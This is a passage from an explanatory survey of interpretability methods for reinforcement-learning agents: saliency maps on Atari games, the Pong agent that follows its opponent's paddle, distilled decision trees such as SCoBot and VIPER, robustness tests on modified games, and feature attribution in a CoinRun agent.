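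They chose blurring because covering part of a picture with a grey square adds a new colour and new edges. A grey square might, for example, raise the probability that an image classifier assigns to "elephant".

Other maps differ in what they change or measure. A gradient-based map uses the derivative of the network's output with respect to each pixel. This takes much less computation than hundreds of reruns, but the derivative describes tiny pixel changes that may not match anything a person would recognise in the game. An object-based map finds whole objects by matching them against templates, paints over each one with the background colour and records the change in Q-values. An attention-based map displays the weights an agent gives to regions of its input as it computes, so it requires a different agent, built with a component that assigns these weights. Researchers can also trace an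 output back to a network's hidden layers, as they have done with agents that play the game CoinRun.

### Catching an agent that read the answers

Greydanus and colleagues tested the blur maps in an experiment where they knew in advance what the maps should show. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame, whose brightness encoded a strong expert agent's most probable move. They trained one group of agents to copy the expert using these hints. A control group received random hint pixels, so it had to use the rest of the screen. After 3 million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level on average, and the researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play. The maps clearly differed between the groups in all three games, and the first group's saliency was concentrated on the hints.

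The researchers then showed videos of one Breakout agent from each group to 31 students and asked which had the more robust strategy. Without maps, 11 students chose the control agent and 15 chose the one reading the hints. With maps, 18 chose the control agent and 8 chose the other. Five couldn't tell either time. This is an improvement, though 13 of the 31 still didn't pick the control agent, which was the right answer. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second look may account for some of the change.

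Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this is the only case where Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency, and that Greydanus and colleagues had inserted the feature themselves. The feature was also easy to find because it encoded the right move on every frame and sat apart from the game. The experiment shows that blur maps can expose a crude shortcut, but it provides little evidence about whether people can correctly interpret a map of an ordinary agent, where the bright region might be a ball, a gap or a position on the screen.

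The maps were also useful for debugging. In Ms. Pacman, several partly trained agents had high saliency on the corridors and none on the ghosts they should have been avoiding. This led the researchers to check the reward, which had no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The missing penalty is a plausible reason for the agents' failure, and the researchers might not have noticed it without the maps.

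### Do Breakout agents aim at tunnels?

Strong Breakout agents often open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which lets the ball bounce between the bricks and the ceiling and score quickly. In one episode, Greydanus and colleagues saw the value map light up at the far left of the wall and stay lit for the next 70 frames, which they describe as the agent entering a "tunneling mode". A natural conclusion from the map and the agent's play is that the agent has learned to recognise tunnels and aim at them.

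Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, restate this claim so that an experiment could refute it. In their template, a concept is salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which results in a certain behaviour. For Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel, which leads it to move the paddle to send the ball there. If this is right, moving the tunnel should also move the saliency.

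To test this, they used Toybox, a set of reimplemented Atari games that lets an experimenter set the game's internal state directly. They could move the bricks, ball or paddle, and the game would draw the screen as usual. They trained their agent with A2C, a model-free method that, like PPO, trains a policy and a value estimate together. They measured an object's saliency as the average saliency in a box around it.

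When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks to the left, saliency on the tunnel weakened, and when they shifted them to the right, it strengthened. Because the paddle was on the right, the agent might have been responding only to a tunnel within easy reach. To test this, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. It also did not return when they mirrored the bricks alone, or the bricks, ball and paddle together. They conclude that tunnels and saliency had appeared together largely because of where on the screen both occurred.

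This is strong evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel, but it doesn't show that the agent never aims at one. An agent that had learned to tunnel in only one part of the wall would produce a similar result, and the experiment measured saliency after each change, not where the agent then sent the ball. Whether the agent aims at tunnels anywhere or only in one part of the wall matters for predicting its behaviour, and the original map could not show which was true.

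### The score and the enemies in Amidar

Amidar is a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Since Amidar is deterministic, they suspected that the agent was using the score to tell where it was in a memorised route.

The researchers altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, fixing it for the whole game, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. All four changed the reward the agent collected over 1,000 steps, usually because it died early, and the agent did worse when the displayed score jumped around. The saliency of the score hardly changed. For object-based maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and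 0.27.

The map correctly marked the score as important, since tampering with it changed how well the agent played. But the map looked nearly the same whether the drop in performance was mild or severe, so it could not show how the agent used the score. The experiment is also limited because the score never runs backwards in normal play, so unfamiliar input may have caused some of the drop.

The other Amidar study began with the impression that enemies near the player were more salient in the maps, which would fit an agent that had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the object-based maps showed no consistent relation between saliency and distance for the game's five enemies. When the experimenters moved the enemies closer or further away, the correlations were between −0.06 and 0.04.

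In the blur maps, nearer enemies were slightly more salient during ordinary play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32. Moving the enemies mostly removed the relation, and only one of the five kept a weak correlation in the expected direction, at −0.13. The pattern in ordinary play was real, but a viewer who attributed it to the enemies' distance would probably have been wrong. Something else about the moments when enemies come close, such as where on the board they occur, could produce the same pattern.

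### Three kinds of intervention

Making a saliency map is itself an experiment on the network, since it involves changing the input and recording the effect. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds of change by what else each one affects.

| Kind | Pixels | Game state | Concept under study | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Adding noise to the image |
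| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the Breakout wall |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes by accident | Teleporting the player to test something else |

Whether a change preserves meaning depends on the hypothesis. Mirroring the wall preserves the concept "tunnel" but not the concept "tunnel on the left".

Blurring part of the screen usually produces an image that the game could not draw from any internal state. Breakout, for example, never draws a smeared ball. If blurring the ball greatly changes the network's output, the ball's position might matter, or the network might only be reacting strongly to the smear. Blacking out part of the screen creates the same ambiguity. Changing the game's internal state in Toybox avoids the second possibility because the game draws the ball normally, although a rare arrangement of bricks may still be unlike those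 the network was trained on.

The same paper surveys how researchers had been using saliency maps. Of 90 papers that cited the main methods, 11 used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with more direct experimental evidence. In one of those three, Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pacman agent had memorised positions. They placed an extra pellet beside its usual route, and the agent went past without eating it.

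Some other claims would be hard to test. One is that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues ask what observation could show that an agent had not misunderstood something.

### Two games and one training method

Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps should be used to explore an agent's behavior rather than explain it, because a map can suggest a hypothesis but only a further experiment can confirm it. One objection is that they tested only two games and one training method, with networks that had no memory. They admit that their choice of agent was arbitrary, but say they are studying the method of explanation, not these particular agents.

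That answer seems good enough for the main conclusion. If similar maps can accompany quite different behaviour, a map alone can't establish why an agent acts as it does, and one clear example is enough to show this. The objection is stronger against any claim about how often maps mislead people, because three case studies chosen for their interesting maps can't provide a rate.

*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) compared five methods on DQN agents for four games, using 1,000 states from each. One test replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that reflects what the network learned should change a great deal. The Greydanus maps changed little when the output layer became random, even though that layer has the most direct influence on the choice of action.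 Replacing the blur with black patches made hardly any difference. The Greydanus formula adds up changes in all the outputs, including those that don't affect the choice. Counting only the change in the chosen action's output made the maps far more dependent on the learned weights.

In their other test, Huber and colleagues started from a fully obscured screen and uncovered the pixels that a map ranked highest, 84 at a time. With a good map, the output for the agent's original action should recover quickly. The results depended on how they obscured the screen. In Ms. Pacman, a method called SARFA, which tries to isolate effects on the chosen action, scored 1.70 for recovering that action's advantage from a black screen, against 0.06 for a random map. When the screen started as random noise, SARFA scored −0.74 and the random map −0.22. Rebuilding SARFA's maps with noise raised its score on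 the noise test to 1.12, but its score on the black-screen test fell to about the level of a random map. Huber and colleagues infer that each map shows how sensitive the agent is to one type of disturbance.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

A map could be faithful and still mislead the person reading it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained Ms. Pacman agents with four rewards: for eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and dying quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which goal each agent was pursuing. With SARFA saliency maps, people were right 22.5 percent of the time, slightly below the 25 percent expected from guessing. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. People said they were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers,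 but only about 24 percent of those were right.

The comparison is a little unfair to SARFA, which was designed to explain the agent's next action, not to reveal its goal. But people often read goals into such maps, as in the tunnel claim. A short video of the agent in a similar situation during training did much better, at 53 percent.

These results are a reason to distrust evaluations that ask people whether a map looks sensible. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) proposes a newer saliency method and tests it both by uncovering and removing pixels and by asking people whether its maps are reasonable and match their own understanding. An agent that relies on the score display could have a map that looks unreasonable but is correct.

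Maier and colleagues want to check heat maps against a system whose workings are fully known. They rebuilt the Atari console in software that can calculate derivatives through every step. On 64 games, its memory and screen exactly matched those of XITARI, the Atari emulator that DeepMind released with DQN. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the cannon, but the ordinary derivative of the screen with respect to the joystick is zero because the cannon's position is a whole number, which an infinitesimal change in the input can't alter. A gradient-based map would therefore wrongly show that the joystick has no effect. A smoothed version of the calculation correctly placed all of the joystick's effect on the cannon. Maier and colleagues have so far tested only the console, not a trained agent playing on it.

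The best recent evidence in favour of saliency comes from a study of Breakout agents. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents with each of four methods: A2C, PPO, DQN and QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that predicts a distribution of returns. They added up the saliency within each object over a fixed set of 50 screens and tracked the totals through training. By the end, bricks accounted for about 60 percent of the saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents and about 20 percent in the A2C and PPO agents. This difference was not visible in the scores, since QR-DQN, A2C and PPO all reached about 400.

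The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above had no measurable effect on any group. The difference in brick saliency also appeared with three other ways of computing the maps. In a custom version of Pong with two balls, agents mostly played the ball that had more saliency, even after the experimenters swapped the balls' colours. However, different methods may not agree, and maps of Pong agents have supported conflicting accounts of what the agents rely on.

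This partly answers the objection about training methods. It also suggests that maps are more useful for comparing groups of agents on a narrow question than for explaining a single frame. The procedure is the one Atrey and colleagues recommended, which is to form a hypothesis from the map and test it by changing the game. Someone must label the objects beforehand, though, and relations such as the distance between ball and paddle are hard to label. Beylier and colleagues also tested whether agents rely on the bricks' appearance, which is a weaker claim than that they aim at tunnels. An agent that looks for gaps in the wall and one that uses the remaining bricks to estimate its future score could both fail when the bricks change colour.

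## The Pong agent that follows its opponent instead of the ball

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down opposite sides of the screen to return a ball, and the first to reach 21 points wins. A learning agent plays against a fixed routine built into the game. The agent's score is its points minus its opponent's, so it ranges from −21 to 21. Trained agents usually win easily, but researchers using saliency maps have given conflicting accounts of how the agents win.

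The agent in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* won more than 95 percent of the time, often with a shot that the opponent couldn't reach. In the researchers' saliency maps, almost nothing was salient as the ball approached except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball". They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves, which worked because the ball and the opponent behave predictably. From watching it play, they had first thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aiming for the top.

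In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) tested PPO and DQN agents on a version of Pong in which the opponent was invisible but played as before. The agents could no longer return the ball, and their scores fell to the level of random play. Their saliency maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which a person would also watch, so the agents had seemed to track the ball and aim it past the opponent.

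### A suspicious branch

The clue came from another agent, which Delfosse and colleagues had designed to be readable. It chooses its moves with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the input that ends in an action, so a person can trace the tests that led to any move. In the Pong position the researchers examined, the tests compared the heights of the two paddles and used little information about the ball.

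Following the opponent's paddle works because the opponent's program moves it towards the ball's height, with a small delay. The researchers had a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the positions every ten frames, and found a 99.6 percent correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

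Suppose the agent's paddle is 100 pixels from the top of the screen, the ball is at 82 and the opponent is at 80. The agent would move up whether it followed the ball or the opponent, so training rewards both rules. The rules conflict only when the ball and the opponent are far apart, which rarely happens in ordinary play.

*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) gives some idea of how strong such a correlation must be for a model to rely on it. In its experiments, some language models trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to use a tool came to rely on superficial cues in the prompt. They relied on a cue more when it was more strongly correlated with the task, and largely stopped relying on it when the correlation was below about 80 percent. This threshold may not apply to Atari games, but the correlation in Pong is far above it.

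### From the screen to a decision tree

The readable agent is called a Successive Concept Bottleneck agent, or SCoBot. A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model where all the information has to take the form of quantities that people understand, such as positions and distances. A SCoBot is built in four steps:

1. A program extracts the objects from the latest frames and lists each one's type, size, colour, orientation, and current and previous position.
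2. A fixed set of functions computes relations from this list, such as the vertical distance between two objects, an object's speed, or the point where its path will meet another object.
3. PPO trains a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, to choose actions from these numbers.
4. An algorithm called VIPER distils the network into a decision tree, which means training the tree to imitate it. The tree then plays the game.

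In Skiing, for example, one branch turns the skier right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally. The relations matter because an ordinary tree compares one number at a time with a threshold. It can't subtract the ball's height from the paddle's, so it needs many tests to approximate the distance between them if that distance isn't an input. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees did worse in six of nine games, but the neural networks did noticeably worse in only one.

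### How VIPER copies a network

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER to obtain policies that software could check. The simplest way to copy a network is to record the states it visits and the actions it takes, then fit a decision tree to the records. But a small mistake can take the tree into states the network never visited, which the records don't cover.

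VIPER therefore lets the tree play, records the action the network would have taken in each state the tree reaches, adds these examples to the earlier ones, and fits a new tree. It repeats this many times (80 for Atari Pong) and keeps the tree that performs best.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a mistake would be costly. Before fitting each tree, it draws examples at random with probability proportional to

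$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V$ and $Q$ are the network's state value and Q-values. The weight is the return that the agent would lose by taking the worst action in state $s$ and then following the network. To take some invented numbers, suppose that while the ball is far away, the Q-values of the three moves are 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88. The weight is 0.02. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the right move is worth 0.90 and the others −1, so the weight is 1.90 and VIPER is 95 times as likely to draw this state. For a policy trained without Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead.

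In Atari Pong, VIPER produced a 769-node tree that scored a perfect 21, the same score as the DQN it copied. Without the weighting, reaching that score took a tree with 7,967 nodes.

The 2018 tree received the movements of the ball and its own paddle, but nothing about the opponent. The DQN saw the whole screen and could have been following the opponent, in which case the tree learned to reproduce the DQN's moves from the ball. So a tree can match a network's play while using different information. The SCoBot's suspicious branch shows how that tree chose its move, because the tree itself was playing. That the agents playing from pixels also followed the opponent was only a hypothesis, which was tested by hiding the opponent.

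### Taking the opponent out of the inputs

Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBot by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with an invisible opponent. Its average score in ordinary Pong was 17.5, against 17.2 before the repair, so the agent had not needed the shortcut to win. The new agent won by returning the ball at steep angles, which made it hard for the opponent to reach.

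They also tried adding a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. Agents trained this way did not depend on the opponent. They also had more winning shots to learn from early in training, making one about every 820 steps, while a random player makes one only about every 2,230 steps.

Deleting an input is a more reliable fix, since an agent can't use what it doesn't receive, but someone has to know which input to delete. Watching the opponent makes sense in Pong, so without the tree, few designers would have thought to remove that input.

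### What an opponent that stops moving adds

Hiding the opponent removes the cue, but it also produces an unfamiliar screen with one paddle, so even a network that relied on the ball might fail.

A variant called LazyEnemy mostly avoids this problem. The opponent stays visible but stops moving once it has returned the ball, and starts again when the ball comes back. The screen looks normal, but the opponent's vertical position no longer indicates where the ball is going when the agent needs to know. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested many kinds of agent on LazyEnemy without retraining them. The table gives some of the scores, each averaged over the middle half of the results.

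| Player | Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops moving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Screen | 19 | −15 |
| PPO | Screen | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA (a method with a larger network) | Screen | 9 | 6 |
| PPO | Masks showing where objects are | 19 | 12 |
| PPO | List of object positions | 19 | −20 |
| SCoBot | Relations between objects | 16 | 17 |

One agent received a list of positions instead of a picture, so an odd-looking picture can't explain its collapse. An agent guided only by the ball would hardly have been affected, so most of these agents must have been using the opponent in some way. The scores don't show that they ignored the ball, because a network that used both cues could also fail when the cues conflict. A more direct test would keep the ball where it is, move the opponent up or down, and check whether the agent's paddle follows.

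The SCoBot's steady score fits an agent that can't see the opponent, but the study's tables don't label the SCoBot as repaired or unrepaired. IMPALA's result shows that an agent can largely avoid the shortcut while playing from pixels, although IMPALA was a weaker player to begin with.

The earlier theory that the agent memorised a series of moves could still be right about the agent it described. That agent used a different training method and had a memory, and its maps came from blurring only the latest frame, so it might have remembered the ball's path. The agents from 2024 and 2025 played a version of the game that repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, which makes a fixed series of moves much harder to use.

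### Nine games and two more rewards

Delfosse and colleagues compared SCoBots with ordinary pixel-based agents on nine Atari games. They trained every agent with PPO for 20 million frames, using three random seeds. For the "guided" trees in the table, they removed inputs they considered irrelevant and, in some games, added rewards.

| Game | Pixel agent | Unguided tree | Guided tree | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
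| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 4.3 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 20,182 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | −4,336 |

The guided trees averaged higher scores than the pixel agents in seven of the nine games, about the same in Freeway and lower in Boxing. This is reasonable evidence that a readable policy need not play badly, but the pixel agents were a weak baseline. The researchers' own PPO agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo and 10,433 in Asterix on an older version of the games, without the repeated actions and with clipped rewards. The pixel agents in this comparison scored 790 and 2,127.

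Like other Kangaroo agents, unguided SCoBots stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys, because this earns more points than climbing to the top to rescue the joey. The reward caused this behavior, so removing an input would not have fixed it. The researchers added a reward for moving right on the bottom floor, left on the next, and so on along the route to the joey, with a smaller reward for moving up. Guided agents then completed the level every time.

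This reward is harder to exploit than the targets in CoastRunners because the mother kangaroo loses what she gained if she walks back, as in a potential-based scheme.

Their first attempt at Skiing was less successful. The game gives its main reward for passing between pairs of flags only at the end of a run, so agents struggle to learn which actions earned it. The researchers added a reward based on the skier's distance from the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them, so they also added a reward for speed. With guidance, the agent covered about 83 percent of the gap between random play and the human score. A person could easily see what was wrong with the skier, but the readable inputs had not prevented the mistake in the reward.

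### What the readable agent depends on

The object extractor in these experiments was almost perfect because it read positions from the console's memory, and a robot has no such memory. To imitate a worse extractor, Delfosse and colleagues made it miss objects 5 percent of the time and shifted the positions by a few pixels at random. Agents learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo, but this test used the neural networks from step 3, not the trees.

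People also choose the relations, which limits what a tree can reveal. If a pixel agent relies on something those relations don't cover, such as a detail of the background, the tree won't show it. The relations don't suit some games. In Ms. Pacman, a pellet may be close in a straight line but on the other side of a wall, and the researchers say mazes would require new concepts.

The tree may also play less well than the network it was distilled from, so reading the tree does not replace testing the agent that people plan to use.

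### Games made easier

The LazyEnemy scores come from a much larger experiment. HackAtari is a collection of more than 224 variations on 33 Atari games, made by changing values in the console's memory while the game runs. Delfosse and colleagues tested ten kinds of agent on variations of 17 games. Every kind did worse overall than on the original games, even though the researchers had chosen most of the variations to be no harder.

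In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When the researchers stopped all the cars, the PPO agent's score fell from 31 to about 8 and the DQN agent's from 27 to 0. In Kangaroo, they removed the monkeys and their coconuts, which cleared the way to the joey. The PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Some loss was inevitable because the agent could no longer earn points by punching, but it could still have earned them by collecting fruit or reaching the joey. This supports the view that it had learned little besides fighting monkeys.

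The researchers also recruited more than 120people, each of whom practised one game, played it for 15 minutes and then played a variation for 15 more. On average, people improved in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist and clearly worse in Ms. Pacman, where the variation changed the maze. Everyone played the variation last, so practice probably explains some of the improvement. The evidence for Pong is also weak because people lost badly in both versions, with average scores of about −15 and −12.

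Delfosse and colleagues argue that an agent that fails when a task becomes easier must have learned to choose its actions for the wrong reasons. This seems too strong as a general rule. A road full of parked cars is easy for a person, but the network never saw such an image in training. Recolouring the paddle and ball in Breakout reduced the PPO agent's score from 391 to 4, which shows that the agent depended on their colours but not that it had misunderstood the game. The scores are good evidence that agents are fragile, but researchers need further evidence to identify a particular shortcut, such as the correlation, the branch and the successful repair in Pong.

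SCoBots lost the least performance, about 20 percent overall, and stayed within 30 percent of their original scores in 9 of the 15 games used in the human study. But they often started with lower scores. They scored 21 in Breakout, against 391 for PPO, and 0 in both versions of Kangaroo. Changes of colour could hardly affect them, because they choose actions based on objects and their relations.

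In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games as code that runs on graphics processors. PPO agents trained on 15 of them again tended to do worse on modified versions, and agents found the same shortcut in Kangaroo. The new code lets researchers change things that HackAtari can't, such as the positions of Kangaroo's ladders. An agent can train for 100 million steps in under an hour, so researchers can find a shortcut, change the training and test the new agent in a day.

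### How readable are the trees?

A computer can always list the tests behind a tree's decision. However, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER's trees for often being too deep for people to work through.

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues distilled trained networks into about 40,000 simpler policies, including trees, linear formulas and small neural networks. They translated the policies into plain Python with every calculation written out. They then measured how long each policy took to choose an action, as a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and how much memory its code occupied, as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. Trees were easier than neural networks when measured by time, but a small network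 could be easier than a tree when measured by memory.

No type of policy was best in every task. A tree gave the best balance of score and readability in Pong, where 20 numbers describe the objects, and a small neural network did so in a lunar landing task. In Seaquest, which needs 180 numbers, none of the simple policies reached the score that Kohler and colleagues counted as solving the game. These measurements are easy to make and consistent, but they involve no human readers, so they can't show whether someone would notice a branch like the one in Pong.

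Other recent trees involve similar compromises:

- **Power grids.** The tree in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) has 199 nodes. It chooses the same action as its PPO network in 78.3 percent of test states.
- **Teams of agents.** *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees that software can check, but each agent's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes at a depth of 15.
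- **Balancing a pendulum.** *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps its tree to a depth of seven by adding a hand-made measure of how urgently the pole needs correcting. The tree balances the pole, but it jumps between fixed outputs, and such jerky control could wear out a real machine.

One response is to prune the tree after distilling it. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, the end points where the tree gives an action. Their best method removes the least-visited parts and restores them if the score falls too far. Six leaves were enough to balance a pole on a cart. On two simulated walking robots, the trees scored much lower than the original networks even before pruning (5,023 against 8,898, and 1,815 against 3,917). Pruning by visits may also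 remove a branch needed in a rare emergency if that emergency never comes up in the test runs.

A policy can also be a short program. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a network to drive a simulated racing car, then searched for a program that behaved like it. The simpler copy is not always the worse policy, since the programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and adapt more easily to new tracks.

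The best argument for trees may be that software can check them. Bastani and colleagues built a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent and distilled a network into a tree with 31 nodes. Like the network, the tree played perfectly. They then used a solver, a program that searches for any case that breaks a stated rule, to check whether the tree could ever miss the ball. The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle sometimes moved back and forth and missed. The original network did not fail in that case, though it may have had other faults.

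The researchers fixed the tree by adding one test at the top, then used the solver to prove that the tree would never lose. The proof took less than five seconds but required exact equations for how the ball and paddle move. The researchers had no such equations for Atari Pong, so they couldn't prove the same thing about the 769-node tree.

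## What a CoinRun agent detects and what it pursues

The decision tree that played Pong was readable because its designers had chosen the quantities it could use. A network that plays from pixels has to form its own quantities, and some of them may be visible in its hidden layers. Researchers have looked for them in networks trained on CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. The game generates its levels at random, so an agent trained on enough of them can't rely on memorised routes.

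In 2020, a team led by Jacob Hilton trained a CoinRun agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps and found that its network detected coins, among other things. The following year, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to other parts of the level, and agents trained on the game ran past it.

### From a hidden layer to the value estimate

Hilton's network has no memory and receives one 64 by 64 colour image at a time. The shades of two small squares in the corner of the image show the agent's horizontal and vertical speed. The network outputs action probabilities and a value estimate. Because the coin is the only reward, this estimate is roughly the probability of finishing the level, slightly discounted for delay.

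Saliency maps trace an output back to pixels. Hilton's team traced the value estimate back to the third of the network's five convolutional layers instead. This layer has 32 channels, each of which is a grid of numbers showing how strongly some learned pattern appears at each place on the screen. Let $A(x)$ be the layer's activations for screen $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network, so that the value estimate is $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The attribution, calculated with a method called integrated gradients, is

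$$\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\, d\alpha \odot A(x)$$

In practice, the program scales the activations up from zero in ten steps, averages the gradient over those steps and multiplies the average by the activations. The results add up to $V(x) - F(0)$, so they divide the value estimate, minus a fixed baseline, among channels and positions.

A gradient taken at a single point could miss an important activation. Suppose the value estimate rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2, the gradient there is 0, so the activation wrongly appears not to matter. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by 2 gives 1, the activation's full contribution.

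Thirty-two channels are too many to follow while watching a game. The team therefore collected attributions from a few thousand screens and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers as sums of a few recurring non-negative patterns. Attributions can be negative, so the team separated the positive and negative parts first. Each pattern consisted mostly of one channel. To label a pattern, the team looked at the patches of screen that activated it most. One pattern responded to coins, one to buzzsaws and one to enemies moving left. The researchers overlaid the patterns in different colours on videos of the agent playing, so a viewer could see which objects were raising or lowering the value estimate.

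### Failures and false coins

The agent failed about 1 level in 200, and the team could usually work out why. In one case, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. With no memory of the buzzsaw, the agent drifted too far right and hit it. In another, the platform it was about to land on moved below the visible part of the level. In a third, it pressed "down" to delay a jump, which made it step off a box onto an enemy. These explanations are plausible, but the team picked the examples by hand. Unlucky draws from the action probabilities also contributed to some failures.

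The researchers also searched for moments when the game went much better or worse than the value estimate implied. At one point the estimate rose from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. The shape was next to a wall, and real coins appeared near walls at the ends of levels. At another point the estimate fell from 94 to 85 percent because the crouching agent, grey-blue against a mottled background, resembled a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect how the agent played.

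### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

To test the labels, the team edited the network's weights. If $v$ is the direction in the 32 channels that corresponds to buzzsaws, the matrix

$$P = I - \frac{vv^{\top}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

removes whatever part of an activation lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. The researchers multiplied the next layer's weights by $P$, so that this layer no longer received the buzzsaw signal. Since $v$ was mostly one channel, this was close to disconnecting that channel. They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that ended in each kind of failure.

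| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits had the effects expected from the labels. Blinding the agent to buzzsaws made it hit many more of them and hardly affected anything else. Blinding it to enemies moving left also made it hit more enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn round.

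As the last row shows, making the buzzsaws invisible raised buzzsaw failures by about 32 percentage points, while the edit raised them by about 12, or 39 percent as much. By repeating the procedure, the team could reach about half the effect of invisibility, but no more without damaging the agent's other abilities. The experiment is strong evidence that this channel helps the agent avoid buzzsaws, but the network must also have other ways of detecting them, which the coloured videos did not reveal.

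Neither edit concerned the coin. An agent blinded to coins might well have kept finishing ordinary levels, which would have been an early sign that it wasn't looking for coins.

### Does varied training make networks readable?

Hilton's team found readable features mainly in one layer, where they corresponded to objects. In the early layers they found mostly memorised colour patterns, and in the later ones mixtures that were hard to decipher. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, but their appearance varies little and the rules of the game never change. The team therefore proposed the diversity hypothesis, that a network will usually form readable features at a given level of abstraction, such as that of objects, if and only if its training environment varies enough at that level.

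The argument for "only if" is that without diversity, a network can get reward by memorising, so training does not favour more general features. The researchers expected the "if" half of the hypothesis to hold often but not always, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

To test the hypothesis, they trained networks on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, two networks for each size. Two researchers then judged eight features from each network on whether the feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. The table shows the average results.

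| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features judged readable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 |
| 300 | 67.3 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 |
| 3,000 | 90.1 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 |
| 30,000 | 98.8 | 85 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 |

When the agent was trained on 100 levels, its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left. Its features responded to irrelevant background objects.

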